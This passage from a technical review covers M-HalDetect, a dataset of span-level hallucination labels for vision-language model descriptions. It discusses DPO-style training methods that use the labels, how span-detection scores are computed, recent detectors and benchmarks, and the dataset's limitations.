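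Lee measured this effect in four versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other teams had trained with preference methods similar to DPO. All four hallucinated less, but the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 80.5 percent to between 65.1 and 76.2 percent. Their captions were not much shorter, averaging 75 to 93 words against the original's 90, so checking length alone would have missed the loss.

Lee then made the original model stop earlier, until it mentioned the same share of real objects as each trained version. In two sets of 500 images, stopping earlier reproduced 58 to 86 percent of the reduction in hallucination for three of the four trained versions. The rest was a real improvement, which for the best version was 4.3 of the 11.0 percentage points. None of the four was trained with FDPO, and Lee's proportions may not apply to InstructBLIP. But they show that a large fall in the hallucination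 rate can come mostly from mentioning fewer objects.

More rounds of feedback might have caught the problem. Developers usually train a model, collect judgments on its new output and train it again, but Gunjal and colleagues completed only one round. M-HalDetect therefore has no labels for the mistakes the trained model makes.

### Later methods that use local feedback

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, criticised FDPO because its labels identify what is wrong without showing what would be right. Training against "another person standing near the van" makes that phrase less likely and other phrases more likely, but the label doesn't indicate which of those others are true. Yu and colleagues instead asked annotators to rewrite the hallucinated passages. This gave each of about 1,400 prompts a flawed answer and a corrected one, identical except for an average of 2.65 corrected segments.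 Because both answers have the same prompt, they form the pair that DPO needs.

Their variant, dense DPO, gives tokens in corrected segments five times the weight of other tokens when it scores an answer. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 5 corrected ones, the corrections make up 29 percent of the total weight, compared with 8 percent under ordinary DPO. Like FDPO, dense DPO concentrates training on the errors, but it still compares two answers.

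In a human evaluation with 146 questions and description tasks, 74.7 percent of the base model's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 55.5 percent after FDPO. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5 percent, a difference of about three answers, so the evidence that the extra weighting helps is weak. About half of the total improvement came from fine-tuning on an existing set of questions and answers about images, which lowered the figure to 65.1 percent before any training on the corrections.

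These figures cannot be compared with FDPO's 41 percent because Yu and colleagues used a different model and counted answers with at least one error, while Gunjal and colleagues counted inaccurate words. The main results of *RLHF-V* do not include FDPO.

Corrections by people are expensive, so Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) automated them in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*. They had GPT-4 and its image-reading version, GPT-4V, mark hallucinations sentence by sentence and rate their severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (an error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene). They trained a detector on these judgments and used it to find errors in new answers, which another model then rewrote. The original and rewritten answers formed the pairs.

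Their loss, hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO), multiplies the log-ratio of the rejected answer by its average severity per sentence. A five-sentence answer with one invented object rated 3 has an average of 0.6, while the same answer with one minor error rated 1 has an average of 0.2. More serious errors therefore receive a stronger penalty, which M-HalDetect's labels do not allow. Averaging discards the location of each error, although the rewritten answer still shows what changed. The multiplication also departs from DPO's derivation, because it scales only one reward in each pair, and the normalising term then cancels exactly only when the severity is 1. This is an inference from the formula. Even so, Xiao and colleagues report that HSA-DPO lowered their base model's hallucination rate by 36.1 percent on the AMBER benchmark and by 76.3 percent on Object HalBench, which checks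 descriptions for absent objects.

Newer work refines the paired approach. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) starts from the public HSA-DPO data, adds steps to validate and repair the pairs, and tests a loss with a severity-based margin against HSA-DPO and ordinary DPO. Its variants change both the data and the loss, so the comparison does not show how much each one helped. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) gives every token its own weight in the log-ratio, and the normalising term still cancels between the two answers. A method can therefore focus training on particular words and keep DPO's justification, as long as it has a second answer to compare.

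## What did later researchers find when they used it, and where does it fall short?

Later researchers have used M-HalDetect mainly to train and test hallucination detectors that must find the false passages themselves, which is harder than the original task. Scores are still low. In results from July 2026, no model reached an F1 score of 50 out of 100 on descriptions from M-HalDetect. The dataset is also limited because one model from 2023 wrote all of its text, and the labels do not record what kind of error each passage contains.

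### Finding the spans

The original span-level reward models relied on the annotators' span boundaries. In 2024, Whitehead and colleagues had LLaVA predict the boundaries instead. They gave it a new output layer that labels every token as hallucinated or not, and treated each unbroken run of tokens with the same label as one predicted span.

Whitehead and colleagues counted a predicted span as a match if it had the same label as an annotated span and an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with it. IoU is the number of tokens in both spans divided by the number in either. If an annotator marked all seven words of "a red car parked by the kerb", a detector that marks only "a red car" shares three of them, so its IoU is 0.43 and it doesn't match. A detector that marks "a red car parked" has an IoU of 0.57 and matches if its label is also the same. They calculated one F1 score for accurate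 spans and another for hallucinated spans, then averaged the two.

The best detector trained only on M-HalDetect was a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, which scored 17.98 when trained on 500 descriptions and 31.52 when trained on 10,000.

Human labels are expensive, so the researchers also tried training on synthetic errors first. They started from about 122,000 conversations about COCO images in which GPT-4 had linked phrases to parts of the picture. T5, a text-only language model, then replaced most of these phrases. Its replacements tended to suit the sentence but not the picture, as when "saucers" replaced "a set of bottles". In a check of 50 examples, only 66 percent of the replacements were real hallucinations, and many of the others were still true or just vaguer.

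This extra training raised the score with 500 human-labelled descriptions from 17.98 to 25.30. With 10,000 descriptions, it made no difference to the best detector and added less than one point to the other three. Synthetic errors can therefore make up for a shortage of human labels, but they helped little with the full training set. Small differences in these results may be noise, because after the synthetic training the best detector scored lower with 1,000 descriptions (23.35) than with 500.

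### Why finding spans is harder than classifying them

Whitehead and colleagues also gave their detectors the annotators' spans and classified each span by a majority vote of its token labels. The F1 score then reached 81.63, close to the 83.22 of the original span-level reward model. The LLaVA-1.6 detector that scored 31.52 at finding spans scored 81.58 at classifying them, so it must have recognised much of the false text without getting the boundaries right. The gap between those two scores does not measure how much harder finding spans is than classifying them, because the classification score weights the two classes by their frequency and the span-finding score is a plain average.

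For example, suppose a description contains an invented sentence of 12 tokens, and the detector labels all of them as hallucinated except the fifth and the ninth. A majority vote classifies the sentence correctly. But when the detector has to find the span, the same labels produce three fragments of four, three and three tokens. The longest has an IoU of 0.33, so the result counts as one missed span and three false ones, even though the detector labelled ten of the 12 tokens correctly. Whitehead and colleagues show patchy predictions of this kind from detectors trained on 500 descriptions.

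Nobody knows how high a score is possible, because nobody has measured how well people find the same spans. If two careful annotators often disagreed about boundaries, even a perfect detector would score well below 100.

Sentences avoid the problem because their boundaries are obvious. Whitehead and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions and one worked example, then asked it whether each sentence contained a hallucination. It scored 79.57, compared with 78.37 for the original sentence-level reward model and 73.16 for the older GPT-4 Turbo. The 1.2-point lead is too small to show that GPT-4o was better, but by 2024 a general model could match a purpose-built detector without special training. The researchers could not get reliable labels for single tokens from either GPT model, so locating errors remained the task for which training on M-HalDetect was clearly useful.

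### Newer detectors on M-HalDetect text

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MHALO*, got usable span predictions from general models by asking them to repeat a text with tags around the false parts. Their benchmark has 2,155 items, 500 of them from M-HalDetect's test set. The rest come from the corrections collected for RLHF-V, mathematics problems and a small set that the researchers labelled themselves.

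MHALO also requires an IoU of at least 0.5, but it counts only hallucinated spans:

F1 = 2 × matched spans / (predicted spans + annotated spans)

In one of the paper's examples, a text lists a cup, a spoon and a plate, and both "cup" and "plate" are wrong. A detector marks only "a plate", which has an IoU of 0.5 with "plate" and so counts as one match. The F1 score is therefore 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. Whitehead and colleagues also averaged over accurate spans, so their scores are not comparable with MHALO's.

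In 2025, GPT-4o scored 32.85 on the M-HalDetect items, the highest of nine general models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.59 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 19.64. Cai and colleagues' own detector, HaloDet-4B, scored 47.06 with only 4 billion parameters. But 7,387 of its 17,120 training examples came from M-HalDetect, so unlike the general models, it had the chance to learn where these annotators tend to begin and end a span.

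HaloDet-4B also judged 82 percent of the M-HalDetect descriptions with no marked hallucination to be free of hallucinations, compared with 28 percent for the best of three general models. The general models probably raise many false alarms, but some of the errors they flagged may be real, because M-HalDetect counts text as Accurate when an annotator overlooks an error.

The F1 score is only a moderate guide to quality on M-HalDetect. Three of the researchers graded GPT-4o's predicted spans by hand, and their grades correlated with the F1 score at 0.60, compared with 0.81 on geometry problems.

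Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the newest scores in *HalluScope*. They changed how MHALO calculates overlap, so the scores below can be compared with each other but not with those from 2025.

| Model | F1 score on the M-HalDetect items, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| HalluScope-8B | 45.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.61 |
| HalluScope-4B | 39.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.45 |
| GPT-4o | 32.28 |
| GPT-5 | 31.80 |
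| HaloDet-4B, retrained | 24.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no special training | 13.06 |

GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4o on M-HalDetect, although it scored higher on the RLHF-V items (41.32 against 34.23), which are also mostly text about ordinary photographs. Better image understanding may therefore not be enough to raise a score on M-HalDetect, where a detector also has to reproduce the annotators' habits. The table does not include more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

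HaloDet-4B's weights are not public, so Jin and colleagues retrained it from Qwen3-VL-4B with the original method and data. The training nearly doubled the base model's score, but the retrained model still scored below GPT-4o, which the original HaloDet-4B had easily beaten. How much a detector gains from M-HalDetect seems to depend heavily on the starting model or training details.

HalluScope's training set includes 6,645 descriptions from M-HalDetect, but Jin and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro mark the errors and classify them by type. When three people checked 100 items from the matching test set, which covers all the project's sources, they judged the labels correct for between 76 and 80 percent of them. These labels are also noisy, but the detector trained on them came closest to M-HalDetect's human annotations.

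### No types, severity or corrections

Jin and colleagues needed new labels because M-HalDetect's labels mark a passage as wrong without identifying the type of error. A team that trains a detector on it therefore cannot tell whether the detector misses errors about colour more often than errors about number. This is probably the easiest limitation to fix, since the types can be added later. For MHALO, GPT-4o sorted human-marked errors into 12 types, and reviewers judged 92 percent of its choices correct in a sample of 100 items.

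M-HalDetect lacks severity ratings and corrections, and adding them would require more new information. An invented person counts no more than a wrong shade of blue if the marked text is the same length, because the dataset has no severity ratings like those behind HSA-DPO. The labels also don't provide the pairs that ordinary DPO needs, which would require corrections like those in RLHF-V.

Two newer datasets include error types from the start. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, object that M-HalDetect marks long segments that mix true and false words, has no error types and covers only image descriptions. Annotators could mark single words but usually marked whole sentences, so the objection about long segments applies more to the data than to the design. *ZINA*, which introduced the VisionHall dataset, says M-HalDetect's labels are too coarse to evaluate detectors that must pinpoint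 an error.

| | M-HalDetect | HalLoc | VisionHall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 16,000 descriptions (14,143 released) | 155,953 texts | 6,854 descriptions |
| Source of the errors | InstructBLIP | Mostly inserted by GPT-4 | Twelve models, including InstructBLIP |
| Kinds of text | Image descriptions | Descriptions, answers to questions, responses to instructions | Image descriptions |
| Error types | None | Object, attribute, relationship, scene | Object, attribute, number, text, relation, fact |

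HalLoc is large because its errors were generated automatically. GPT-4 inserts a wrong answer to a question about an image into a correct text. Human reviewers judged 91 percent of the marked errors in a sample to be real. But inserted errors differ from those a model makes on its own. Only about 5 percent of the words in HalLoc's image descriptions are hallucinated, compared with roughly 30 percent of InstructBLIP's text in M-HalDetect. A detector trained on HalLoc mostly learns to find isolated wrong words in otherwise correct text.

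VisionHall contains models' own mistakes, marked by 211 people, and is less than half the size of M-HalDetect's public release. It also provides corrections, though most are in a separate set of 20,000 synthetic examples.

### Where an error begins and ends

The newer datasets also have stricter, though differing, rules about which words to mark. If a description mentions a red car and the car is blue, HalLoc marks both "red" and "car", while under VisionHall's instructions annotators mark only "red". M-HalDetect's definitions leave the choice to the annotator. A fixed rule makes labels more consistent, which should help in both training and testing. However, a detector trained under one rule can score lower under another even when it finds the same error.

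Some cases remain ambiguous under any rule. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a picture shows a black shirt and white pants, and a model describes "black pants". The mistake could be either the colour or the garment. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the span "black pants" counts as a match for either word, but "black" and "pants" do not match each other.

### Omissions

M-HalDetect's labels cover only what a description mentions, so researchers have to measure coverage separately to find out whether a method that removes hallucinations also removes true details. Jin and colleagues did so on the AMBER benchmark when they used HalluScope's feedback to revise descriptions by LLaVA-1.5. The share of hallucinated objects fell from 7.5 to 4.2 percent, while the share of real objects that the descriptions mentioned barely changed, from 50.7 to 50.8 percent.

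VisionHall's images come with long, human-written captions that cover nearly everything in the picture. Its labels also mark only errors, but researchers could use the captions to check what a description leaves out.

### Everyday photographs and English text

COCO's photographs show everyday scenes, so M-HalDetect gives a detector little training on charts, documents or diagrams. MHALO and HalluScope address this gap by adding geometry and other mathematics problems, and HalluScope's training data also includes tasks that involve reading text in images.

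The photographs are also old and public, so models trained since 2023 may have learned from them even though they come from COCO's validation images. A model that has memorized a picture or its captions could score higher than it would on a new image. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about POPE in *FREAK*. VisionHall takes its images from a different collection.

However, its text is in English, like M-HalDetect's, so neither dataset can be used to test whether a detector works in other languages. Anyone who translated the descriptions would also have to mark the spans again, because the same error may fall on different words in another language.

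### One model from 2023

Because InstructBLIP generated every description, a detector trained on the dataset may learn patterns specific to that model. The original reward model also helped with mPLUG-Owl and, slightly, with LLaVA, but this only partly addresses the concern because both models also date from 2023.

VisionHall gives some idea of how the mix of errors has changed, which M-HalDetect cannot show. Wrong objects account for 42 percent of the errors in VisionHall's human-labelled descriptions, and misread text accounts for 3 percent. For GPT-4o, the figures are 30 and 12 percent. Better models may invent fewer objects and try to read more of the text in a picture, which gives them more chances to misread it.

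More recent models still make mistakes of the kinds found in M-HalDetect, but it takes harder tests to expose them. Yin and colleagues report that models have nearly reached the top scores on POPE and AMBER. Their own test has 1,799 questions about realistic images with one detail edited to defy common sense, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom. The best models from 2025 answered about 45 percent correctly, compared with 87 percent for a group of 100 students. In 45 percent of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the answer that common sense would suggest instead of the one the image showed. Yin and colleagues designed their images to provoke this mistake, and ordinary photographs would provoke it less often.

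Tests from late 2026 also find basic errors of perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, pooled four systems' first attempts at 387 visual reasoning tasks. It recorded 181 cases of a misidentified object, person or role, and 117 of a misread orientation. *HumanSightBench* (2026) used 2,876 questions that people answer easily and found consistent weaknesses in areas ranging from reading text to tracking objects.
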